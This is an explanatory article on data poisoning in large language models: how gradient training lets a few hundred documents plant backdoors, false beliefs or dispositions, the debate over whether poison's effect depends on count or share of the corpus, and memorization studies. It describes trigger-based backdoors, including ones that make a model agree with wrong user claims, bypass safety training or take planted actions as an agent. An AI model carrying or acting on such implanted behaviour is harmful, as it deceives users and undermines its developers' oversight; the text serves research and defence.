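# How Few Training Documents Can Implant a Behaviour in a Large Language Model

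## What it means to implant a behaviour through training data

A large language model is a program that generates text, and it learns nearly everything it can do from the text its developers train it on. That text consists of millions or billions of documents, mostly from the public web, and no one reads more than a small fraction of them before training. Some may teach the model things no developer would have chosen, such as a false claim or an odd behaviour triggered by one rare phrase. The question is whether a few hundred such documents, among hundreds of millions of ordinary ones, can change how the trained model behaves.

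Whether a small number of documents can change a large language model's behaviour depends on how training works and on what counts as a change. Training looks at first like a kind of averaging, in which so few documents would have little effect, just as a few hundred unusual ballots do not swing a national election.

### How documents change a model

A model's corpus is all the text it trains on. Software splits the corpus into tokens, the units a model reads, each usually a word or part of a word. Most companies keep their corpora private, but Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published theirs in full. Olmo 3 is a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Its main training mix contains 5.93 trillion tokens in 3.87 billion documents, or about 1,500 tokens per document. Roughly three quarters of the tokens come from web pages, and most of the rest come from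 academic papers and computer code.

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining. The model reads a stretch of text and gives every possible next token a probability; the training program then checks how much probability went to the token that really came next. The lower that probability, the larger the error. (The usual measure is the negative logarithm of the probability, so a token that the model rated at 50% costs 0.7 and one that it rated at 1% costs 4.6.)

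Learning happens in gradient steps. In each one, the program takes a batch of text, has the model predict every token in it, and works out for each of the model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it, which direction of change would reduce the error. It averages the results over the batch, because, as Wollowski (2024), in *Large Language Models*, explains, the numbers may fluctuate if a network trains on one item at a time. Then it moves every parameter a little:

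new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × average gradient over the batch

The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the move. A document acts on the model directly only in the steps whose batch contains it, and there it is one item in an average. Later steps without it can reinforce the change it made, leave it alone or undo it. The push from a document is also stronger the worse the model predicted its text, so text the model already predicts well teaches it very little. The push on the correct token's score is proportional to one minus that token's probability, which makes it 99 times as strong at a probability of 1% as at 99%.

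The amount of text a model should be trained on depends on its size. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) used more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, to study how best to use a fixed amount of computation. It found that a model with twice as many parameters should be trained on twice as many tokens. In practice, the compute-optimal amount is about 20 tokens per parameter, or 12 billion tokens for a model of 600 million parameters and 260 billion for one of 13 billion. Developers now often use much more data. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was pretrained on about 850 tokens per parameter, about 42 times the compute-optimal amount.

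A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually in three stages:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers to example requests.
- In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers to make the better one more likely and the worse one less.
- In reinforcement learning, it produces answers of its own, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score.

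These stages use far less text than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts post-training for the Olmo 3 family at 45 billion tokens, less than one per cent of the number used in pretraining.

### Poisoning, triggers and backdoors

A poisoned document is a training document that someone has written or altered to change how the trained model behaves. The rest of the training data is clean data. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a glossary and taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) separates it from model poisoning, in which the attacker also interferes with the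 training procedure and hands over a finished model. An attacker who runs the training has many more ways to change the model's behaviour than one who can only add text. Everything here concerns added text unless otherwise noted.

Gradient updates work the same way whether the training documents come from an attacker or from safety researchers, who plant false beliefs in models to see how the models act in situations that are hard to stage.

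A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger is often a word or a string of characters, but Fendley and colleagues also describe subtler triggers, such as a sentence structure, and attacks that need no trigger. Vassilev and colleagues add that a trigger has to be rare in normal use. If it were common, the odd behaviour would appear often and somebody would notice. This rarity also makes backdoors hard to find by ordinary testing, which will hardly ever include the trigger by chance.

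In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a small model learns to answer factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In the poisoned version of its training set, some examples contain a trigger, and in those the model's answer agrees with the user. After training on this version, the model still answers Lima when a user says that the capital of Peru is Quito, but it agrees on Quito if the trigger is present.

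Researchers need at least two numbers to judge the result. The attack success rate is how often the implanted behaviour appears when the trigger is present, which in this example is close to 100%. Clean accuracy is how often the model does its normal task correctly when the trigger is absent, here about 88%, the same as before the poisoning. Either number can mislead without the other. For example, if the implanted behaviour is agreeing with the user, a model that agrees with everyone has a perfect attack success rate but no backdoor. Some experiments also test near-triggers, strings that resemble the trigger, to see whether the behaviour depends on the exact trigger.

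Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text on average. If the model gives each successive token a probability of one in ten, the text's perplexity is ten; for random text it is very high. Perplexity is therefore useful for testing a popular kind of backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish. Experimenters compare the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger, and a bigger gap means a more effective attack, as the AI company Anthropic explains in its account of one such experiment. Researchers like this backdoor partly because they can measure it right after pretraining, whereas many of the more worrying behaviours show up reliably only after fine-tuning. Perplexity does not work as a measure for behaviours that produce fluent text, such as naming the wrong capital, because the perplexity of that text is not unusual. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large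 Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) notes that perplexity can also help defenders pick out poisoned samples.

### Four things a document can leave behind

"The document changed the model" can mean several things, and much confusion about how many documents it takes comes from running them together.

The narrowest implanted behaviour is recall of a passage. A model given the first lines of a common software licence will often continue with the rest, word for word. Researchers call this verbatim memorization, and they test for it by giving the model the beginning of a training passage and comparing its continuation with the original. A model may be able to complete a passage this way without using its content in any other context.

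Implanting a fact or belief takes more than getting a model to memorize text. A model that has memorized a news report about a town's new mayor can complete the report's sentences, but it must have learned the fact to say who should receive a letter about the town's potholes. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) uses "believe" to mean that a model behaves as if something were true, and tests this at some distance from the original wording. The models had to debug code whose correct fix depended on the planted fact, estimate quantities several steps of reasoning away from it, and hold to it when a user objected that authoritative sources disagreed. For ordinary facts, frequency appears to matter a good deal. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) compares 16 models and reports that recall of scholarly references improves with the size of the model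 and with how common the topic is. This evidence is correlational, and it uses counts of published works as a proxy for the contents of the training data, because the researchers had no access to the corpora.

Training data can also implant a triggered behaviour, or backdoor. For example, an assistant might normally answer in English but switch to German when one rare phrase appears. The model only has to learn a link between an unusual input and a kind of output. It need not learn any new claim about the world, and the rest of its behaviour can stay the same.

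The broadest effect is a general disposition or a general loss of quality. An assistant whose training data is full of flattery may flatter everybody, and one trained on badly scanned books may misspell words in any conversation. These effects appear without any special input, so testers look for a shift in average behaviour over many ordinary requests. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) studies one such disposition, how well or badly aligned a model is, and traces it to how the pretraining text portrays AI.

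The boundary between recalling a training text and being influenced by it more widely is not sharp. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained models on 1,320 short texts, one per experiment, each built around a keyword. After training on a text that associated joy with the colour vermilion, a model also gave vermilion as the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin. The researchers measured memorization as the factor by which training raised the keyword's probability in its original context, and the spillover, which they call priming, as the same factor averaged over other contexts. In the first few gradient steps, the two scores rose together in PaLM 2 models but not in Llama or Gemma models. A test of recall therefore cannot replace a test of wider influence, or vice versa.

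One set of documents can also have several effects, including unintended ones. Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained on documents meant to implant a single false belief also became worse at telling real people, places and things from invented ones, although their scores on standard tests of ability held up.

The same number of documents need not suffice for all four effects, and the published figures differ widely. A gibberish backdoor has taken 250 documents. Sutradhar and Roger used 10,000 for each false fact, although they did not look for the minimum. Sun and colleagues found that three exposures to a text were enough to produce the usual pattern of spillover, which is stronger for more surprising texts. However, their batches held only eight items, so the text made up an eighth of every training step in which it appeared. These figures come from different models, stages of training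 and standards of success, so they cannot be used to rank the four effects by difficulty. They do show that any claim that a few hundred documents are enough must specify the effect. Anthropic warns that the pattern it found for gibberish may not hold for more complex behaviours, such as bypassing a model's safety training.

### From a count to a share

The amount of poison in a training set can be measured by count or by share. The count is the number of poisoned documents. The share, which many papers call the poisoning rate, is the fraction of all training data that those documents make up. Converting between the two requires only the length of the documents and the size of the corpus.

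In the standard example, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used 250 documents to implant the gibberish backdoor in models of several sizes (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*). The poisoned documents averaged about 1,680 tokens, so together they contained about 420,000. That is 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12-billion-token corpus and 0.00016% of the largest model's 260-billion-token corpus. If documents in the larger corpus are about as long as those in the Olmo 3 mix, it holds some 170 million of them, and roughly one in 700,000 is poisoned.

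A fixed number of poisoned documents makes up a smaller share of the corpus as the corpus grows, so keeping the share constant means adding poisoned documents in proportion. The table also applies this arithmetic to a corpus the size of the Olmo 3 mix, which nobody poisoned in this experiment.

| Corpus | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed to keep the share at 0.0035% |
|---|---|---|
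| 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |
| 5.93 trillion tokens | 0.000007% | about 124,000 |

Post-training sets are much smaller than pretraining sets, so the same number of examples makes up a larger share of them. *Alignment Pretraining*, which follows the Olmo 3 recipe, used 2.1 million examples for supervised fine-tuning, of which 250 would be 0.012%.

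Dilution is the weakening of rare content's effect as the amount of other data around it grows. Repeating the smallest model's result on a corpus of 5.93 trillion tokens would take about 124,000 documents if dilution is strictly proportional, so that only their share of the corpus matters, but still only 250 if just their number matters.

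## Three views on whether rare documents matter

The gap between 124,000 documents and 250 comes from two views of how training works. On the share view, the effect of poisoned documents depends on their proportion of the training data. On the count view, a model picks up the behaviour after a certain number of exposures, and the amount of other data hardly matters. A third, conditional view is that the number needed varies too much with the behaviour, the documents, the model and the later training for any single figure to hold. Most researchers qualify these views, but the unqualified versions make the disagreement easier to see.

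### The case that share decides

Pretraining pushes down the average error over the whole corpus. If a fraction ε of the corpus is poisoned, that average is

average error = (1 − ε) × error on clean data + ε × error on poisoned data

This formula does not include the size of the corpus. A model trained to the minimum would end up the same with 250 poisoned documents among 12 billion tokens as with 5,400 among 260 billion.

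Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) use this formula in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* to prove that, if the errors change smoothly with the parameters, a small share ε of poison moves the parameters in proportion to ε but worsens predictions on clean text only in proportion to ε². The clean model is already at the minimum of its error curve, where the slope is zero, so a small change in the parameters barely increases the error. Halving the poison would then quarter the damage. In their training runs, however, the damage followed a different power of ε, which varied with model size and training time, and much of the paper tries to explain why. They study overall quality, though, which a backdoor can leave unchanged.

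The next premise is that a model has limited room. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, compare an ideal model to someone packing a knapsack with whatever is worth most per unit of space. Suppose that one more unit of capacity would cut the error on a set of biographies by v, or the error on ordinary web text by w. If the biographies make up a share r of the corpus, they get the space only when

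r × v > (1 − r) × w

Below that critical share, the model performs best by ignoring the biographies altogether. Longer training does not help, because it adds web text in proportion to the extra exposures, so r does not change. In the experiments, small models recalled almost nothing below the threshold, even after hundreds or thousands of exposures to each biography. A larger model has already learned more of what it can from web text, so w is smaller and the critical share is lower.

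This is the best argument for the share view, but it applies better to large bodies of fact than to a backdoor. One of the biography sets described 320,000 people with five facts each, or 1.6 million facts. A rule that links one trigger to one kind of output should take up very little of a model's capacity.

The last premise is forgetting, in which later training on other text undoes a document's effect. If 250 documents are spread evenly over 12 billion tokens, one appears every 48 million tokens. Over 260 billion tokens, one appears about every billion, so there is far more clean text between documents that can undo the effect of the last one.

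Some researchers openly hold the share view for memorized text. *Hubble* (2025), a suite of open models for studying memorization, lists dilution as one of two best practices for reducing it. Research on poisoning has mostly assumed the share view by measuring poison as a share of the training data.

### How poison came to be a percentage

Early research on poisoning mostly tried to make a classifier less accurate overall. A percentage is a sensible measure for these attacks, since they require poisoning a fair part of the data. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, criticised previous work for mostly assuming that a significant proportion of the training data was poisoned, such as 20%. They instead put backdoors into face recognition systems and reported the number of poisoned images: 5 for the narrowest backdoor and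 about 50 for a more general one, in a training set of about 600,000.

Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) also counted poisoned examples in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, before the present argument about large language models began. They added up to 50 examples to a sentiment classifier's 67,439 training examples, and up to 150 to the training data of a dialogue model and a translation model.

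Researchers still usually gave the amount of poisoned data as a percentage. Chan, Tay and colleagues (2020), in *Poison Attacks against Text Datasets with Conditional Adversarially Regularized Autoencoder*, described their attack on text classifiers as adding 1% poisoned data. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) used 3%, "following previous works". *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) used fine-tuning sets of 5,000 examples and poisoned between 0% and 2% of them, or at most 100 examples.

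In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) raised an early objection to comparing attacks by the percentage of data poisoned, which they called "the standard budget measure in the poisoning literature". When they held the percentage at 1% and varied the size of an image dataset, the attacks' success followed no consistent trend. Two attacks that each poison 1% of the data are therefore not comparable if one dataset is ten times the size of the other.

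Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, applied the convention to pretraining. They poisoned 0.1% of the corpus, and as little as 0.0001% for one attack. Models of every size trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so cutting the share of poisoned documents tenfold also cut their number tenfold, and the results fit either view.

The choice of unit matters when extrapolating to larger corpora. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, 0.1% is 15 billion tokens, or about nine million documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. An attack on that scale looks infeasible for almost anyone, and more so as corpora grow. Souly and colleagues set out to test the assumption that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the corpus. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) still give the attacker a budget of 0.1% in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*,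 a later study of models that operate a computer.

### The case that count decides

The count view starts from how badly a model predicts an odd string followed by something unexpected. Because these errors are large, a poisoned document's share of the useful learning can be much larger than its share of the text.

To unlearn a link between a trigger and a behaviour, a model needs examples in which the trigger appears and something else follows. Clean data contains almost none, because the trigger is rare by design, and doubling the corpus adds very few. False claims are easier to counter with more clean data. Documents that name Quito as the capital of Peru compete with every clean document that mentions Lima, and doubling the corpus doubles the number of those clean documents.

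The argument also needs clean text without the trigger to leave the link alone, and this is its weakest premise. Everything a model learns is stored in the same parameters, so training on unrelated text could still wear the link away. A simple sketch shows how much hangs on this. Suppose that each exposure strengthens the link by an amount a, and that clean text wears it down at a steady rate λ per token. After n exposures spread evenly over a run of T tokens,

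strength ≈ a × n × (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

If clean training barely erodes the link over the whole run, so that λT is far below 1, this comes to a × n, and only the count matters. If the erosion is fast compared with the length of the run, it comes to (a/λ) × (n/T), and only the share matters. The sketch leaves out many factors, such as changes in the learning rate and the size of the model. But it suggests that the two views differ over how fast clean training erodes a rare link, and that each could be right for runs of a different length.

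Souly and colleagues are the main proponents of the count view, though their explanation differs slightly from the one above. They point out that larger models, which train on larger corpora, also learn from fewer examples. On this account, clean data may well dilute the poison, but the extra parameters make up for it. The difference matters to developers because, without dilution, 250 documents would be enough even for a small model trained on an enormous corpus, whereas if the two effects cancel out, 250 would be enough only when the model grows along with the data.

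It is also unclear whether to count poisoned documents or the training steps that include them. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model may need a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data. The two counts are about the same when poisoned documents are so sparse that nearly every one falls in its own step, but when many share a batch, more documents are needed to reach the same number of steps.

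### The case that it depends

The count argument depends on a trigger that is absent from clean data, and the knapsack argument depends on a large body of facts competing for room. Many behaviours that people worry about involve neither. For example, a model can slightly favour one of two rival companies without a trigger, and its clean data contains plenty about both. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted preferences of this kind in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They measured the poison as a share of tokens, and the strength of the effect varied with that share, document format, model size and whether fine-tuning followed.

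Earlier results suggested that the same amount of poisoned data affects some behaviours more than others. Wallace and colleagues found that 50 examples containing the trigger phrase gave complete control of a sentiment classifier, while a dialogue model only began to change at about that number. Zhang and colleagues tested four behaviours, each with 0.1% of the pre-training data poisoned. Three measurably survived post-training, but the fourth, a backdoor for bypassing safety training, did not.

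The documents matter as well as the behaviour. Hu and colleagues held the share of poisoned data, the model and the kind of trigger fixed, and got success rates of 3% and 93% from two ways of writing the poisoned documents. (They counted a success if any of 32 attempts at a request produced the planted action.) With a different kind of trigger, 2,500 documents in 100 billion tokens had only a weak effect. That is ten times the number that Souly and colleagues needed, in a corpus less than half the size of their largest. However, these documents averaged only about 200 tokens, so the two sets of poison were similar in total length, about 500,000 tokens against 420,000. Whether one behaviour needed more poison than another therefore depends on whether the poison is measured in documents or tokens.

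People who hold the count view concede part of this. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data and whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training. One could believe that each behaviour needs a certain number of documents regardless of corpus size, and that this number differs by a factor of a hundred between behaviours.

The conditional view is too vague to test unless it includes what the number of documents needed depends on most. One testable version is that changing the behaviour or the documents alters this number more than changing the amount of clean data does.

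### What the views predict for a larger corpus

Suppose 250 documents suffice in a corpus of 260 billion tokens. For a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, about 58 times as large, the share view predicts that an attacker would need about 14,400 documents. The count view still predicts about 250, which would be 0.0000028% of the tokens. At 1,500 tokens per document, the larger corpus holds ten billion documents, so the model would be learning from one document in 40 million.

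The share view's forecast depends on the starting point. The same 250 documents also sufficed at 12 billion tokens, and scaling up in proportion from there gives a forecast of about 312,500 documents. A defender of the share view could answer that 250 was more than the smallest model needed, since 250 being enough does not mean that fewer would have failed.

If links weaken slowly during training, the answer falls in between. Suppose a link formed at the start loses about a tenth of its strength over 260 billion tokens, which an experiment could easily miss. The formula above then gives about 1,400 documents at 15 trillion tokens. Finding no change over the range researchers have tested is therefore weaker evidence about much longer runs than it seems.

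People who hold the conditional view won't estimate how many documents are needed without knowing the behaviour. They can accept 250 documents as a starting point for gibberish output measured straight after pretraining, but they would want a separate experiment for an agent that must take one particular action after full post-training.

### Where the views part

The most basic disagreement is about whether a model retains any trace of a rare document by the time it trains on the next one, a billion tokens later. If it doesn't, exposures cannot add up and the count view is wrong. The share view assumes that the model forgets, and that premise is false if traces persist.

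The most direct test is to add clean data while keeping the poisoned documents and the model fixed. Under the share view, the effect should fall in proportion to the poisoned documents' share of the data, while under the count view it should stay the same. Under the conditional view, it should depend on how much of the added data is relevant to the behaviour, so a false claim about a capital city would fade faster than an association with a meaningless string.

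The kind of behaviour is the main consideration in the conditional view, but it is secondary to the amount of poison in the other two.

The three views differ less clearly on the effect of later training. Post-training adds more clean data, and if that data rarely contains the trigger, a backdoor should survive it by the reasoning behind the count view. But post-training can also work against the behaviour itself, for example by teaching a model to refuse the requests that the backdoor is meant to make it comply with.

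The effects of model size and the amount of data are hard to separate because compute-optimal training increases both together. A compute-optimal model for 15 trillion tokens would have 750 billion parameters. Testing whether 250 documents would also be enough for a model a hundredth of that size, trained on the same corpus, would distinguish between two explanations. Either more data doesn't dilute the documents' effect, or it does and larger models offset this by being easier to influence. The direction of the size effect is also disputed. Hu and colleagues found larger models easier to poison, whereas Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of the planted preference after fine-tuning.

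How much this matters for security depends on who can get documents into the corpus. On the share view, a larger corpus is harder to attack because an outsider has to get more documents into it. On the count view, the number needed stays the same even as developers collect more pages from strangers. Graf and colleagues follow the count view. They take 250 documents as the target and estimate how many attempts an outsider would need to reach it, given that most planted text never makes it into the training data.

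## What models retain from text they see only a few times

Poisoned documents can add up only if the effect of each one lasts until the model trains on the next. Researchers have looked for such lasting effects since at least 2018, mostly out of concern for privacy and copyright. They test how training on a passage once or a few times changes a model. Models almost never reproduce text verbatim after training on it once. Subtler effects are common, but detecting them takes much more careful experiments.

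### How to measure a trace

The safest way to test for memory is to plant something that nobody could guess. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, added sentences containing random numbers or words to training data and called them canaries. One of them ended in a random nine-digit number. After training, they ranked that number among all billion possible ones by the probability the model gave to each. A model that had retained nothing would be equally likely to put the planted number anywhere in the ranking. Their score is called exposure:

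exposure = log₂(number of possible sequences) − log₂(rank of the planted one)

Suppose the secret is a three-digit code, with 1,000 possibilities. If the planted code ranks 500th, its exposure is 1, which is typical for a code that was never in the training data. If it ranks 125th, its exposure is 3, and if it ranks first, its exposure is about 10, the maximum. Each extra point halves the number of guesses someone with access to the model would need. A code ranked 125th would hardly ever appear in the model's output, so exposure can detect traces that reading the output would miss. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) uses exposure on fine-tuned models for this reason. A single measurement proves little, though, because a code the model never trained on will score 3 or more by chance one time in eight.

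Extraction, the usual test for verbatim memorization, is cruder because it checks only whether the model's most probable continuation of a training passage matches the original. According to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), researchers commonly use a prompt of 50 tokens and require the next 50 to match. This gives only a lower bound on what the model retains. A model fails if it gets even one of the 50 tokens wrong, including when it ranks the right token a close second, and it might have reproduced the passage from a different prompt. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026), which requires a match of 32 tokens, questions whether such a strict test is a robust definition of memorization.

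The most informative method, which also takes the most compute, is to train two models on the same data, except that only one is trained on the passage. If that model predicts the passage better than the other does, the improvement comes from training on the passage, not from how predictable the text is.

### Repetition, model size and prompt length

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known measurements of extraction. The researchers tested the four GPT-Neo models, which have between 125 million and 6 billion parameters and were all trained on the Pile, a public corpus of 825 gigabytes. They drew about 500,000 sequences from the Pile, with equal numbers for each length and each level of repetition, and prompted the models to produce the last 50 tokens of each sequence.

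The share of sequences that a model could complete rose with the logarithm of three quantities: the number of parameters, the number of copies in the corpus, and the length of the prompt. Each tenfold increase in parameters added 19 percentage points. The number of copies ranged from 2 to about 900. The largest model completed 33% of the sequences from a prompt of 50 tokens and 65% from one of 450. Because the model was the same in both tests, the difference is clear evidence that extraction finds only part of what a model retains.

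These percentages are high because the sample contained far more repeated text than the corpus does. In a random sample, the largest model completed about 7% of sequences 1,000 tokens long. Some of those sequences were easy to predict, since GPT-2 XL, which was not trained on the Pile, completed 2%.

The trends are also more reliable within a family of models than across families. The OPT models were trained on a deduplicated corpus that overlaps with the Pile, and the 66-billion-parameter version completed a smaller share of Pile text than the smallest GPT-Neo. Carlini and colleagues could not tell whether this was due to careful data preparation or the slightly different mix of data.

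*Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) let models of up to 1.5 billion parameters generate text without prompts, and estimated how often each 100-character training sequence would reappear in output as large as the training data. A sequence with ten copies in the training data reappeared about 1,000 times as often as one with a single copy, compared with ten times as often if models reproduced text in proportion to its copies. Sequences with one copy hardly ever reappeared, and the usual tests for detecting training text did little better than chance on them.

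Removing duplicates from the training data sharply reduces recitation. Kandpal and colleagues compared two models of the same size and found that the one trained on a deduplicated web corpus emitted about a twentieth as much training text as the one trained on the original. In the 2022 study by Carlini and colleagues, deduplication reduced the share of extractable sequences from 3.6% to 1.2% among those with fewer than 35 copies in the original corpus. Deduplication did not help with sequences that had more than about 100 copies, possibly because the software missed near-copies. The method that Kandpal and colleagues tested removes matching runs of at least 50 tokens, so it does not affect a short phrase that recurs in otherwise different documents.

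*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) showed that commercial models can still reproduce long, near-verbatim passages of copyrighted books when repeatedly asked to continue. However, famous books are poor evidence about rare text because they are copied and quoted all over the web.

How much a model memorizes depends heavily on the training method. The Apertus models are an open family with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Their developers planted passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of old books, up to 128 times in the pretraining data. *Apertus* (2025) reports no verbatim memorization at any number of copies. The models were trained with Goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens out of the error calculation, so they are never trained to predict every token of a passage.

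### Memory or good guessing

A model can complete a passage that it has not memorized if the passage is easy enough. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yang and Potts, 2024) makes this its main objection to claims that models memorize text they have seen once. Of the sequences that a 6.9-billion-parameter model from the open Pythia family could complete, 94% appeared at least once in every five million training examples. The researchers read through the other 6%, which looked like memorized rare text.

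- 54% were templates, with the variable parts usually given in the prompt.
- 21% were variants of other texts, differing for example in spacing or punctuation, so that the count of copies was too low.
- 17% followed a pattern, such as a run of ordered numbers.
- 8% combined common phrases in a way that the prompt made clear.

A version of the model saved before it trained on a passage could often already complete that passage. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) retrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens and tested it on sequences that had no exact copy in the training data. The model completed 74.4% of them word for word.

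Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, reached a similar conclusion by training models on deduplicated datasets of different sizes. As the datasets grew, the models completed a smaller share of training sequences, until that share was almost exactly the same as for text outside the training set. Memorization was then no longer needed to explain the completions that still succeeded.

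Huang and colleagues also tested single exposures by putting a new passage into one training batch and following the model for 200 steps. With 128 items in a batch, the 6.9-billion-parameter model could recite at most about 12 tokens of the passage, or about five when they shuffled its tokens. The model retained less of the passage when batches were larger, as one would expect if each step averages over its batch, and Pythia's pretraining used batches of 1,024. The researchers consider it extremely unlikely that a model with 6.9 billion parameters or fewer could recite an arbitrary passage after training on it once.

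This objection doesn't apply to random canaries, because skill at English doesn't help a model predict a random number. In the 2018 experiments by Carlini and colleagues, a model with 600,000 parameters, trained on five megabytes of financial news, completely memorized a nine-digit number that they had inserted once. This shows that memorization is real, but the model saw the number many times, because it made many passes over its training data. In a run on a tenth of the data, exposure was 3 after the first pass and 8 after the third.

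The same researchers also planted canaries in the training data of Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails. The model trained on about a billion sequences. Canaries that appeared about once had negligible exposure, and even 10,000 insertions raised it only to 10, far too low to extract the canary. Bordt and Pawelczyk found that canaries made of rare tokens were the easiest to memorize, and that increasing the number of copies from one to 16 doubled the measured privacy risk. For ordinary text that appeared once, the standard tests showed no signal.

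Huang and colleagues are largely right about recitation. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy, calls the danger of verbatim recall overrated, especially for text that appeared fewer than four times. But a document that a model cannot recite can still change its predictions, and recitation tests cannot rule out such a change.

### What one exposure leaves behind

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, October 2026) reports the most careful experiment on text seen once. The experiment repeated the mid-training stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. This stage follows the main part of pretraining and covers 50 billion tokens, during which the learning rate falls to zero. A coin flip decided which document to add to the training data from each of 7,814 pairs matched by source, length and difficulty. The comparison was the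 developers' own run, which used the same data in the same order without the added documents.

For 4,832 of the pairs, the inserted document was new to the model and was added to the training data only once. The effect was measured as the new model's improvement over the comparison model in predicting the inserted document, minus its improvement on the document left out. It averaged 0.022 natural-log units per token, so one exposure made each token about 2% more probable. The effect had the expected direction in 85% of pairs. Over a document of 1,000 tokens, an effect of 0.022 per token makes the whole document about four billion times more probable, but it is still far from the most probable continuation.

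This effect is also smaller than the variation between documents. A test using the comparison model identified only 3.8% of training documents at a cutoff that wrongly flags 1% of documents left out of training. However, thirteen matched pairs were enough to detect in four cases out of five that the model had trained on a collection. That explains how other researchers could find no signal in single documents even though the documents had left one. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) found a similarly faint trace by comparing two open model families on 747 sentences whose number of copies in each training corpus was known. The family that had trained on more copies of a sentence predicted it only slightly better, with a rank correlation of −0.08 between copies and error at 7 billion parameters, where −1 would be a perfect relation.

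Banaei and colleagues also inserted some scientific papers several times, and the effect grew in proportion to the number of copies. The last column of the table applies their averages to a 40-token passage.

| Copies | Rise in log-probability per token | Factor for each token | Factor for a 40-token passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023 | 1.02 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 1.04 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 0.080 | 1.08 | 25 |
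| 8 | 0.159 | 1.17 | 590 |
| 16 | 0.328 | 1.39 | 500,000 |
| 32 | 0.726 | 2.07 | 4 trillion |

This partly explains why repetition has a disproportionate effect in free generation. The log-probabilities of a passage's tokens add up, so gains in the probability of each token multiply across the passage. By the same arithmetic, ten copies should make a 40-token passage about a thousand times as probable as one copy does. Kandpal and colleagues also found a factor of 1,000 when they counted 100-character sequences, which are roughly 40 tokens long, but the close match must be partly luck because the models and texts were different. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) supports the idea that exposures add up. In its experiments with GPT-2, a ninth identical copy of a passage still left a detectable trace.

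The trace of a single exposure also fades. Banaei and colleagues saved a version of the model about every two billion tokens and tracked each document's effect from the first version saved after its insertion. After another 2 to 4 billion tokens, 68% of the peak effect remained. This fell to 39% after 8 to 13 billion tokens and 19% after 25 to 34 billion. The true losses are larger, because the first measurement came on average a billion tokens after the exposure. At the end of training, early and late documents had left about equally strong traces, but only because the learning rate was higher when the model saw the early ones, so the fading can't be seen from the final model alone. After post-training, 89% of the average effect remained.

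These figures partly support both the share view and the count view. The trace survives the billion tokens that separate poisoned documents in the largest experiment by Souly and colleagues, so exposures can accumulate, but most of it is gone after a few tens of billions. If a backdoor's link also lost half its strength every ten billion tokens, then by the formula for accumulating exposures, 250 documents spread over 12 billion tokens would leave the equivalent of about 170 fresh exposures, and 250 spread over 260 billion tokens only about 14. Yet Souly and colleagues found 250 sufficient in both cases. A backdoor may fade more slowly than ordinary text, larger models may make up for the loss, or 14 fresh exposures may be enough.

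### How much a model has room for

According to the knapsack argument for the share view, models lose rare content because they lack the capacity to store it. Morris and colleagues measured this capacity by training small models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. Random sequences contain no pattern to learn, so if a model helps compress one into fewer bits, it must have memorised some of it. As the researchers increased the number of sequences, the total number of bits saved rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 per parameter.

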